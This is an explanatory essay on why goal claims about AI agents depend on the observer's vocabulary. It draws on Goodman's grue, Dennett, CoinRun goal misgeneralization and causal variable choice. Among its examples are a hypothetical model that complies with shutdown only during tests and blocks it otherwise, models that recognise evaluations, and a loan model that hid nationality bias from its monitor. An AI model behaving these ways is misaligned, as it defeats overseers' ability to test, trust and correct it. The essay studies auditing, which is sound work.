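# Observer-chosen vocabularies and the testing of goal claims about AI agents

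## What makes a goal claim depend on the observer's vocabulary?

People who study AI agents often describe them by their goals. An agent here is any system that takes in a situation and acts on it, such as a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that runs commands on a computer. A goal claim summarises what the agent has done so far and predicts what it will do next. The observer chooses the words for both, and several sets of words can fit the same behaviour equally well. The choice makes no visible difference until conditions change, when claims that agreed on every past case can predict different actions.

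Suppose a warehouse robot can stop on any of four tiles, and three observers watch it for 20 runs. Every run ends on the tile that has the charger and yellow paint and is nearest the door. One observer reports that the robot's goal is to reach the charger, another that it is to reach yellow, and the third that it is to get as near the door as it can. Each report fits all 20 runs. The same tile is also the best lit, but none of the observers recorded light.

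If the robot picked among the four tiles at random, the chance of all 20 runs ending on this one would be about one in a trillion, so the observers have good reason to think something about the tile matters. But nothing in their notes favors any one of the three reports over the others.

### Records, vocabularies and goals

The observers' notes are a behaviour record, which lists the situation, the action and the outcome for each run. An entry such as "stopped on the yellow tile" applies a predicate, a description that is true or false of a situation or outcome. An observer's vocabulary is the set of predicates the observer uses to keep the record. Here it contains "has the charger", "is yellow" and "is nearest the door", but not "is best lit". The observers could add a column for brightness later if they had also filmed the runs, but not if they had kept only the three columns.

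The robot's policy is the rule that maps its situations to its actions. The observers do not know this rule and have seen only the actions it produced in 20 cases. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions, and an observer who uses one models the agent as trying to make those numbers large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as a function R that gives a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher expected total of these numbers, with later steps counting for less.

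One reward function for the robot could give 1 for stopping on the charger tile and 0 for stopping anywhere else. Another could do the same for the yellow tile. The two assign identical rewards in all 20 runs, but they would differ if somebody moved the charger to an unpainted tile.

A goal hypothesis is a claim, stated in some vocabulary, that an agent tends to bring about outcomes of a certain kind. So "The robot's goal is to reach the charger" does not imply that the robot contains a reward function or any representation of chargers.

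Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal of reaching the corner is also optimal for the true goal of reaching the cheese. Their definition presupposes a designer who knows the true goal. Someone watching the robot from outside has only rival hypotheses. This observer can look for a separating case, a situation in which predicates that always coincided before no longer do and the hypotheses predict different actions. Moving the charger would create one. But observers can plan separating cases only for hypotheses they can state, so someone who records only chargers, paint and doors has no reason to move a lamp.

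The list of hypotheses about an agent's goal also has no natural end. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese has the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, staving off hunger, or claiming the cheese now to eat later. More generally, they see no easy way to distinguish a goal described by a list of conditions from one described by the same list plus another condition. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" raises a closely related problem in the philosophy of induction.

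### The intentional stance

The standard philosophical account of why anyone would credit a machine with goals is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the example of a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict its moves from its physics or its program, but both are too complicated to use during a game. It is easier to assume that the machine has certain information and goals, and to work out the most reasonable move. In the procedure described in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. On this view, anything whose behaviour the procedure predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs and desires. Observers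 are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether their predictions come true is an objective fact. Dennett later developed this idea under the name "real patterns".

Dennett recognized that the intentional stance leaves the choice of words open. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, even though it is natural to say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. An engineer could connect the same device to a water tank or a train and have it regulate the water level or the speed. Dennett therefore rewrote its belief with placeholders, as the belief that some A is too F or too G. He argued that fewer readings fit a system as it gains more ways of sensing and acting, until in practice only one remains. He thought the possibility of radically different but equally good readings of a human being was negligible in practice.

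The warehouse robot is much closer to the thermostat. Language models are harder to place, since their behaviour is varied but little is known about what drives it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply Dennett's account to language models and point out that animals are easier to interpret because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at their desires. An observer can therefore take an animal's desire as given and infer its belief from its action. An observer of a language model has no such list of likely desires and has to infer beliefs and desires together from the actions alone.

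### Three faults in a goal claim

A goal claim that fits every case so far can still be faulty in three ways that people easily confuse. The observer may have adequate words but pick the wrong one, which more tests in the same words will correct. The vocabulary may lack the variable the agent responds to, in which case more such tests can make the observer more confident in a false claim. Or the words may be so loose that any behaviour would confirm the claim, so more such tests add nothing.

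Suppose the robot's policy responds to yellow, but an observer has reported the charger as its goal. The observer's vocabulary contains the right predicate, "yellow", and moving the charger away from the paint will expose the mistake. In the best-known real case of this kind, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game whose only reward came from reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

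That result rules out "go to the coin" but is consistent with both "go right" and "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues tested which of the two fit better by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go right". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a widely used summary of the field, says the agent navigated to the coin's original location. This is true of the ordinary test levels, but read as a goal, it gives the wrong prediction for the level with the permeable wall.

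A missing variable is harder to notice. Suppose the robot's policy responds to brightness, which is not one of the observers' three predicates. The observers move the charger to another tile and then repaint the tiles. Each time, the robot still goes to the old tile, so they rule out the charger and the color yellow. Only the door is left, and they conclude that it explains the robot's behavior. They tested this conclusion carefully, but it is false, and it will fail when the lamp over that tile burns out. Their reasoning was correct given their assumption that the answer was one of the three predicates.

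Something similar happened with colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They described this as generalising by colour and not by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, revisited this experiment by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They noticed that the original software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. When they removed that difference, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

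The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now chose the line over the gem, so they appeared to prefer shape after all. The researchers propose that this happened because the agents receive images as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green grid would go to a green line, while one that used the red grid would go to the yellow gem when the other object was green. Which grid an agent learned to use varied with the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a training run's starting conditions.

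"Colour or shape?" was therefore a poor question to ask about these agents, although the colour channel does not fully explain their preferences. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for about 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line, a weaker relation than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected.

A newer paper, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), found the opposite bias, with shape mattering more than colour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. They gave every object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object of an unseen pair the agent would reach more often, so the agents' choices were fairly coherent in situations they hadn't been trained on. The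 shape bias appeared when Brown and Young averaged the scores by feature. The coherence is good evidence that there is something to describe, but weaker evidence that "shape" and "colour" are the right descriptions, because the experimenters built the objects out of those two features and averaged over them.

One could reply that an observer's word can name the goal even if the agent responds to something else. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and they take this to show that the environment partly defines a goal. That may be right about what the word "goal" means. But anyone predicting the mouse's behavior still needs to know that it searches for something yellow, since it might well run to a yellow sponge.

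The remaining fault is a vocabulary so loose that the claim cannot fail. An observer who says that the robot seeks "a suitable tile", and calls a tile suitable because the robot stopped there, will also score 20 out of 20. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. One could predict its behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If the lectern is an intentional system, he wrote, "anything at all is". Everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put, and Dennett had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit that.

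Formal measures of goals can run into the same trouble. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure that scores how directed an agent is at a goal by how well one can predict its actions by assuming it pursues that goal optimally. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. The measure's inventors had proved that an agent scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, which seems to answer this objection. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, and that whether an agent "can affect" a goal depends on how the observer models the situation. For the warehouse robot, a simpler check is to ask the observer before the next run which stops would count against the claim.

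Some imprecision in a description is acceptable. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no definite answer to whether this person believes the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and for most purposes none is needed. If two descriptions predict the same actions in every situation that matters, both are acceptable.

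### What is at stake in an audit

Auditors try to find out, usually before release, how an AI system will behave in use. They can test only some situations, so they need goal claims that also cover the rest. If they report that a model avoids weakening human control over it, people who rely on the report will apply it to servers, users and instructions that no auditor tested.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, in which an automated auditor, itself driven by an advanced AI model, tested each model for four kinds of misaligned behaviour, with twenty runs over several constructed scenarios for each kind. An AI judge then graded the results from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the model carried out the behaviour in full. These grades measure how often a model takes an available opportunity to weaken a control over itself. According to the report, they do not establish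 that it would do so in deployment, partly because the model may recognise the scenarios as artificial. Looking like a test may therefore play the same role in this audit as the lighting does in the warehouse example. If every scenario looks like a test, the scores alone cannot show whether the model is responding to the opportunity or to that appearance. The developers separately recorded how often models remarked that they were being evaluated, so the vocabulary includes at least part of that variable.

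The words for outcomes matter as much as the words for situations. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. An auditor could record this as "deceives the monitor", a description that would cover both a model that plans to hide its reasons and one that has picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. These two models might behave differently if somebody switched the monitor off, since the first would no longer have a reason to hide anything, while the second would keep writing as before.

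Researchers also look inside models, partly because a system with unwanted goals could behave well while doing so served those goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that no established method exists for attributing goals to agents, and they combine tests of behaviour with readings of a model's internal states. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a labelled property, such as the position of a goal, from those activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the situation or of the activations, made to see what else changes.

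Arghal and colleagues had a language model steer through small grids to a goal square, and their probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. Their behavioural tests also show that the evidence about a model's goal depends on what the observer records. In grids with a key but no door for it to open, the model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, which fits the hypothesis that its goal was that square. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. An observer who recorded only whether the model reached the goal would miss this behaviour.

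## Why can the same behaviour confirm different goals?

If the observers had watched the warehouse robot for 2,000 runs instead of 20, every extra run would still have supported all three of their reports equally, as long as the charger, the yellow paint and the spot nearest the door stayed together. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) and called it the new riddle of induction. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century why past regularities justify any prediction at all. Goodman's riddle arises even if we trust past regularities, because any set of observations fits many regularities that lead to conflicting predictions.

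### Grue and bleen

Suppose that people have examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. They seem to have good reason to expect that other emeralds are green too. Goodman then defines an object as "grue" if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All the emeralds in the sample are grue as well as green, so the rule that takes us from "all observed emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are green" also takes us from "all observed emeralds are grue" to "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald that nobody examines before t is grue only if it is blue. The same stones and the same rule therefore support both the prediction that the next emerald dug up after t will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

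Nobody accepts the prediction of a blue emerald, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. As Dorst (2014) points out in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calling "green" projectible and "grue" unprojectible is no help if we can only find out which predicates are projectible by asking which predictions we already accept.

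The usual objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied by defining an object as "bleen" if it is examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention t to define our word "green", because for them an object is green if it is examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen. Which words seem to involve a time depends on which pair the speaker learned first. Goodman concluded that whether a predicate is purely qualitative is "an entirely relative matter".

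Richard Swinburne replied in 1968 that one can see that a stone is green without looking at a clock, which is not true of grue. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, think that this test rejects some good predicates and accepts some bad ones. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, yet a pollster can sensibly project it from a random sample of a group to the rest. A useless predicate can also avoid mentioning times and places. If no two emeralds have exactly the same mass, one can list the exact masses of the sampled emeralds and define a predicate as "has one of these masses or is blue". Every sampled emerald satisfies it, but projecting it to the other emeralds would imply that they are all blue.

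### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to compare how often people had used the words in past predictions. They had used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, and he called this record of use entrenchment. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he proposed dropping the one whose predicates are much less entrenched.

Many philosophers have found this too accidental to be a foundation for induction. Dorst explains that they wanted a justification, while Goodman mainly wanted to describe accurately which inductions people accept. Goodman saw little difference between the two. In his view, a rule of induction is justified by its agreement with the particular inferences we are willing to make, and we adjust both the rules and the inferences until they agree.

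Even judged only as a sorting rule, entrenchment gives an auditor of AI systems little help. "Charger", "yellow" and "door" are all well-established words, so the auditor can't use entrenchment to choose between the reports on the warehouse robot. "Deceives" and "resists" are old words too, but their record comes from predictions about people and animals. If a colleague lies about a missed deadline, we can guess that the colleague will also lie when asked a follow-up question, because people remember what they said and fear blame. An auditor who calls a language model deceptive assumes that similar predictions will hold for the model, but the word's success in predicting what people do is weak evidence for that. The same is true of "sandbagging", an old word from poker and sport for hiding one's strength, which researchers have only recently applied to AI systems that deliberately underperform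 on tests.

Entrenchment can also favour the wrong word. "Yellow" and "line" are among the most entrenched predicates, while "has high values in the green grid of the image" has almost never been used. Yet the grids helped to explain why the maze agents seemed to prefer colour in one test and shape in another.

Dorst has a more basic objection: a word's past uses do not settle what it means. He uses an example from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), in which a person has never added a number as large as 57. All that person's past uses of "plus" fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. It is hard to name a fact about the person's past that makes "plus" mean addition. Dorst argues that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no easier to identify than facts about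 which groupings matter in nature, so Goodman's solution fails by his own standards. This is a practical difficulty for words applied to AI. The loan-assessment model in the previous section learned to write critically about some nationalities, and its monitor did not notice. Centuries of using "deceives" to describe people do not determine whether the word applies to what the model did.

### A grue-like goal

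Grue is easy to dismiss because nobody thinks a stone's colour depends on when someone examines it, but the same construction is harder to dismiss when it describes an agent. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tests in which an operator orders a language model to shut down. The model can either comply or block the order, and it complies every time. Say that a model "complocks" in a run if it complies and the run is a test, or if it blocks the order and the run is not a test. The model has complocked in all 200 runs.

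"The model tends to comply" and "the model tends to complock" both fit the record perfectly. But if an operator gives the same shutdown order outside a test, the first predicts that the model will shut down and the second predicts that it will block the order.

Probability theory shows exactly how little the 200 tests contribute to the choice. Write E for the record, C for compliance and K for complocking. By Bayes' rule,

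P(C | E) / P(K | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | K)] × [P(C) / P(K)].

If the observed result was certain under both hypotheses, the fraction in the first pair of brackets is 1. An auditor who thought compliance 1,000 times as likely as complocking before the tests should still think so afterwards, and running 200,000 tests would not change that ratio. The tests all but ruled out a model that blocks half of all shutdown orders, but any confidence in compliance over complocking must come from something other than the test record.

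An odd predicate can even be the right one for predicting an agent. Thorn and Schurz imagine a woman, Tamara, whose sensor detects whether objects are grue. When she learns that she examined all her emeralds before t, she can work out that they are green. Thorn and Schurz argue that she then has as good a reason to expect other emeralds to be green as someone who saw the colour normally. But suppose an engineer fits the sensor to a sorting robot and programs the robot to collect whatever triggers it. Until t, the robot collects green stones. From then on, it collects blue ones among the stones that nobody had examined before t, so anyone who wants to predict which stones it will pick up needs the word "grue".

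Thorn and Schurz explain why projecting "green" is usually safe and projecting "grue" is not. They assume that the sample is random and that an object's own properties would have been the same whether or not it was sampled. They call the second assumption domain stability. In their simulations, they drew 100 objects at random from 10,000 and compared how common an ordinary property was in the sample and in the whole collection. The average gap was never more than about 0.04. They then tried a grue-like counterpart, which applies to sampled objects that have the property and to unsampled objects that lack it. If all 10,000 objects have the ordinary property, the counterpart applies to the entire sample but to only 1% of the collection, a gap of 0.99.

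This argument works for emeralds because examining an emerald does not turn it green. Thorn and Schurz note that projecting "green" would also be unreliable if examination did turn emeralds green. We cannot assume domain stability for language models, because a model that recognises a test may act differently, and whether it "complies" would then depend on whether the case is in the sample. The tests are also not a random sample of the model's future use. The argument for projecting "green" rather than "grue" therefore does not support projecting "complies" rather than "complocks" unless the auditor has some independent reason to think that testing does not affect the model's behaviour.

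### CoinRun

Rival goal predicates can both be ordinary descriptions. In the video game CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" coincide, though the designers did not intend to make an agent's goal ambiguous. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and dies if it hits an obstacle on the way to the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like. The obstacles and layout vary greatly between training levels, but the coin is always at the right-hand end.

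Langosco and colleagues, whose agent still ran to the right-hand end after they moved the coin, also examined the agent's critic. This part of the network estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates guide the training of the policy. The estimates were high near the end of a level, with no discernible difference between levels with and without a coin in view. When the agent ran through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, although the agent did not stop there. So "reach the wall" described the critic well and "go right" described the policy well, even though both were parts of the same agent and had the same training.

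The choice of what to record also matters. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 with the coin placed at random. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An observer who recorded only whether the agent got the coin might describe it as a clumsy coin-seeker. But a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, just by running into it. The researchers thought the 3.63-percentage-point difference might come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

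Researchers soon found that they could often prevent the problem by including training levels in which the two predicates did not coincide. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, which greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and also tried scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level. The agent then went to coins anywhere in the level, including places where none had appeared in training. This approach worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and then let the cheese vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. A few training cases that separate the predicates therefore do not guarantee that an agent has stopped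 relying on the old coincidence.

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, tried a different remedy. Their proprietary algorithm let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and compared what it saw there with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. A person then looked at a typical picture for each and picked the coin. After further training on that choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, did so in 65.42%. The first agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the paper is generous in presenting this as a solution to the CoinRun problem. But it is a good demonstration that breaking the tie required both levels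 in which the two candidates rewarded different behaviour and a person who knew which candidate the designers had intended. An auditor who wants to know what an existing agent pursues can also use such levels, but has to judge from the agent's behaviour, not the designers' intentions.

### Does simplicity break the tie?

When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar assumption about AI agents, writing that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its training data. Compliance certainly looks simpler than complocking in English, but it might not in a language with a different vocabulary.

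Because every run ends in either compliance or blocking, one can define complocking very briefly. Let the symbol ↔ mean "both or neither". Then

complocks = (test ↔ complies), and

complies = (test ↔ complocks).

The definitions have the same form and length. The complocking hypothesis is the longer of the two in a language with a basic word for compliance, but the shorter in a language with a basic word for complocking. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, describes a more extreme version of the trick. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold, and then write the whole theory as the single short equation Ξ = 0.

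Computer scientists have a precise measure of simplicity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. It too depends on the programming language. If K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A, and K_B(x) is the length in language B, then for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

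The constant c is at most about the length of a program that translates between the languages. It does not grow as x gets longer, but it can be arbitrarily large, because a language designer can give any favoured hypothesis a one-symbol name and its rivals very long ones. Suppose an auditor gives each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. If compliance is ten bits shorter than complocking, the auditor will initially consider it about 1,000 times as likely, and an auditor who uses the other language can start out with the reverse. Enough evidence that distinguishes between two hypotheses will eventually outweigh a bad starting point. The shutdown tests do not distinguish between these two, so the auditors would keep disagreeing by the same factor however many tests they ran.

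Scorzato thinks simplicity can still decide between theories if we also require that a theory's basic quantities be directly measurable. A direct measurement gives one connected range of values. A thermometer may read 20 degrees give or take one, but never "either about 20 or about 30". Suppose somebody measures the colour of a new emerald very close to time t, with a slightly inaccurate clock. The result is one small range in terms of green and blue, but two separate ranges in terms of grue and bleen, because the observer cannot tell whether the measurement came before or after t. On this view grue is a derived quantity, and a theory stated in terms of it has to include the extra definitions. Scorzato acknowledges that, 70 years after Goodman's book, no solution to the riddle has won wide acceptance.

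The proposal does support using "complies" in records, since an auditor can identify compliance from a log, but to identify complocking the auditor must also know whether the run was a test. However, the proposal concerns what is easy for the auditor to measure, and a model may detect signs of a test as easily as the shutdown order.

A measure of what is simple for the agent would help an auditor. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier for them than the intended one, either because the network learns the relevant features more readily or because the substitute leads to more frequent success. In their maze example, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped the agent earn reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent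 still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A preference for keys is not obviously simpler to describe in English than a preference for chests, and one has to study agents and their training to find out that it is easier to learn. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found that simplicity is also of limited use to observers who must infer an agent's goal and its competence together.

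### Similarity depends on which predicates count

Instead of asking which goal is simplest, an auditor may reason that an untested situation is similar to the tested ones, so the model will probably behave similarly. Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that this reasoning also needs a prior choice of predicates. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that, without such a choice, an ugly duckling and a swan have as much in common as two swans do.

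If an operator pauses a model's job (A), an operator switches off its server (B), and a user closes a chat window (C), most people would say that A and B are the most alike. When predicates true of the same events are counted as one, there are eight possible predicates for these three events: one true of none of them, three true of exactly one, three true of exactly two, and one true of all three. A and B share two of these, the one true of only A and B and the one true of all three. Each of the other two pairs also shares two.

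Any two events share the same number of predicates, however many events there are. With n events there are 2^n predicates, because each predicate is either true or false of each event. A predicate that is true of two given events can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares exactly 2^(n−2) predicates. With ten events there are 1,024 predicates, and every pair shares 256.

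The theorem assumes that all predicates count equally, but people don't treat them that way. Most would sensibly give "an operator intervenes" a lot of weight and "happens to A or C but not to B" none, so their judgement of similarity comes from the weights. Training in effect gives a model its own weighting, and the model may treat a paused job like a closed chat window and unlike a switched-off server. Testing the model on all three events might reveal this, but counting shared predicates cannot.

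### Two descriptions of one causal system

Experiments seem to offer a way out. If the auditor changes one thing at a time and watches what happens, the agent's reactions should show which variables matter. But "one thing" also depends on the vocabulary. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, showed this with two particles that have no influence on each other. Call their positions P and Q. A different observer describes the same system with the variables

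C = 2P + Q and D = P + 2Q.

No information is lost, because we can recover the positions as P = (2C − D)/3 and Q = (2D − C)/3. Suppose P is 2 and Q is 3, so that C is 7 and D is 8. If the first observer moves one particle so that P becomes 0 and Q stays at 3, C falls to 3 and D falls to 6, so the second observer sees two variables change. If the second observer instead lowers C from 7 to 4 and keeps D at 8, P drops from 2 to 0 and Q rises from 3 to 4, so the first observer sees two variables change, and each can object that the other's intervention did not isolate a single variable.

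In *Green and grue causal variables* (2016), named after Goodman's puzzle, the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt extended Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, a large and widely used class in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He argued that the two sets of variables are hard to tell apart quite generally in such models, not just in contrived examples. He then asked how far the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help in choosing between them.

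Spirtes's example suggests that an intervention does not decide the matter by itself, because the person carrying it out must already know what it means to change one variable and leave the rest alone. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong makes the same point about the standard theory of causal models, which defines an ideal intervention relative to variables already chosen and has no procedure for checking that choice. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) notes that, in practice, a model may clearly imply what follows when someone sets a variable B to 5 but leave unclear which real actions count as doing so.

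For the particles, physics gives a reason to prefer one description. They are in different places, so a person can push one without touching the other, whereas changing C alone requires moving both in a coordinated way. Spirtes doubts that this helps much elsewhere, because variables such as intelligence and personality do not occupy separate places. The maze agents are a similar case. Their images consisted of separate grids for red and green, but an experimenter can equally well describe a picture by its total brightness (red plus green) and its balance (red minus green). Changing the balance while holding brightness fixed changes both grids, and changing only the green grid alters both brightness and balance, so whether an experimenter has changed only the colour can depend on the description used.

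Simplicity is a better guide to choosing variables here than it was with grue. Spirtes's two positions are statistically independent, while C and D have a correlation of 0.8 even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. In other examples, redescribing a simple chain of causes produces loops and correlated errors, which make the causal structure much harder to infer from data. An investigator who finds that a change of variables removes such complications has some reason to adopt the new variables. But this reason comes from how the system behaves, and only someone who has thought of the better variables can use it.

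A vocabulary can also lose information that no translation can restore. Dong gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines one kind that promotes heart disease with another that protects against it. A diet trial might find that patients with medium total cholesterol have less heart disease than patients with high levels, but its results would depend on how the diet changed the mixture of the two kinds. In a test of a language model, "threat of shutdown" could similarly combine scenarios that involve a pause with scenarios that involve permanent deletion.

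### Natural properties and small samples

The most common reply to Goodman is that we should project natural properties, meaning those shared by things that really resemble one another. In this spirit, James Woodward and others have proposed criteria for choosing variables. Thorn and Schurz do not think a property has to be natural to be projectible. In their simulations, projection worked even for arbitrary collections of objects with nothing in common, as long as the choice of sample did not affect which objects belonged to the collection. Natural categories did have an advantage when the sample was small.

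To test this, Thorn and Schurz generated collections of a million objects, each with four measurable qualities. The objects clustered around eight randomly placed prototypes, which represented natural kinds. They then sorted the objects in two ways. One method cut the range of a single quality into eight equal slices, ignoring the other three. The other used a standard clustering algorithm to put similar objects from a sample into eight groups, then assigned every other object to the nearest group. For six sample sizes, with 100,000 collections each, they measured how far the share of objects in each category differed between the sample and the whole collection. The clusters gave more accurate estimates than the slices when samples were small, but the advantage faded as samples grew. Thorn and Schurz describe the effect as small, but they expect creatures whose survival depended on quick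 generalisation to come to use natural categories.

This is a reason for auditors to prefer categories that follow clusters in the data, since they often work with small samples, perhaps a few dozen runs for each kind of behaviour. But unlike auditors, the algorithm in the simulation had access to all four qualities around which the objects clustered. However carefully the observers in the warehouse grouped their runs by charger, paint and distance from the door, no cluster would have pointed to the lamp.

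## How much of a goal can be inferred from behaviour alone?

Once an observer has chosen a vocabulary, a computer can search for the goal that best fits the recorded behaviour. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function and a program learns a policy that earns as much reward as it can. The inverse method starts from an observed policy and looks for reward functions that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. Researchers have since applied the method to driving, among other things, because drivers find it hard to describe exactly what they are trying to achieve.

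### From actions to rewards

The observer begins by listing the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. Suppose a candidate reward function gives state s the reward R(s). If the agent follows its policy π, the value of s is the reward there plus the value of what comes next:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′).

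The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The observer then checks whether the agent could have done better anywhere by choosing differently. The candidate is consistent with the behaviour if

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

Many reward functions would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. A function that gives 0 everywhere does so for any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other. The observer therefore needs a further rule to pick one. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that made the agent's actions much better than the alternatives and gave a reward in only a few states.

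Large problems have too many states for a separate reward in each, so researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s).

The function φ turns a state into a list of numbers called features, such as 1 if a tile has the charger and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w set how much each feature counts. The observer writes φ, which expresses the observer's vocabulary as numbers, and the computer finds w. If two states have the same features, they get the same reward whatever the weights are. So if the features cover only chargers, paint and doors, no choice of weights can describe a robot that goes to a lit tile and avoids an otherwise identical dark one.

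In the warehouse robot's 20 runs, the chosen tile had the features (1, 1, 1) for charger, yellow and nearest the door, and the other three tiles had (0, 0, 0). Any weights with a positive sum make the robot's choice the best one. These include (1, 0, 0), which describes a robot that wants the charger, and (5, −2, −2), which describes one that likes the charger but dislikes yellow and the door.

### Noisy choices and missing features

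Real agents make mistakes, and under the strict test above a single slip can rule out the true reward function. Many researchers therefore use a noisy-choice model, in which an agent usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value of each option).

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more often. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a β of 2, it picks the better one about 88% of the time. Doubling every value and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the product of β and the values.

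*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version of the inverse method, which looks for a policy that matches the agent's behaviour on the chosen features and is otherwise as random as possible. Anything the features leave out therefore appears in the result as noise.

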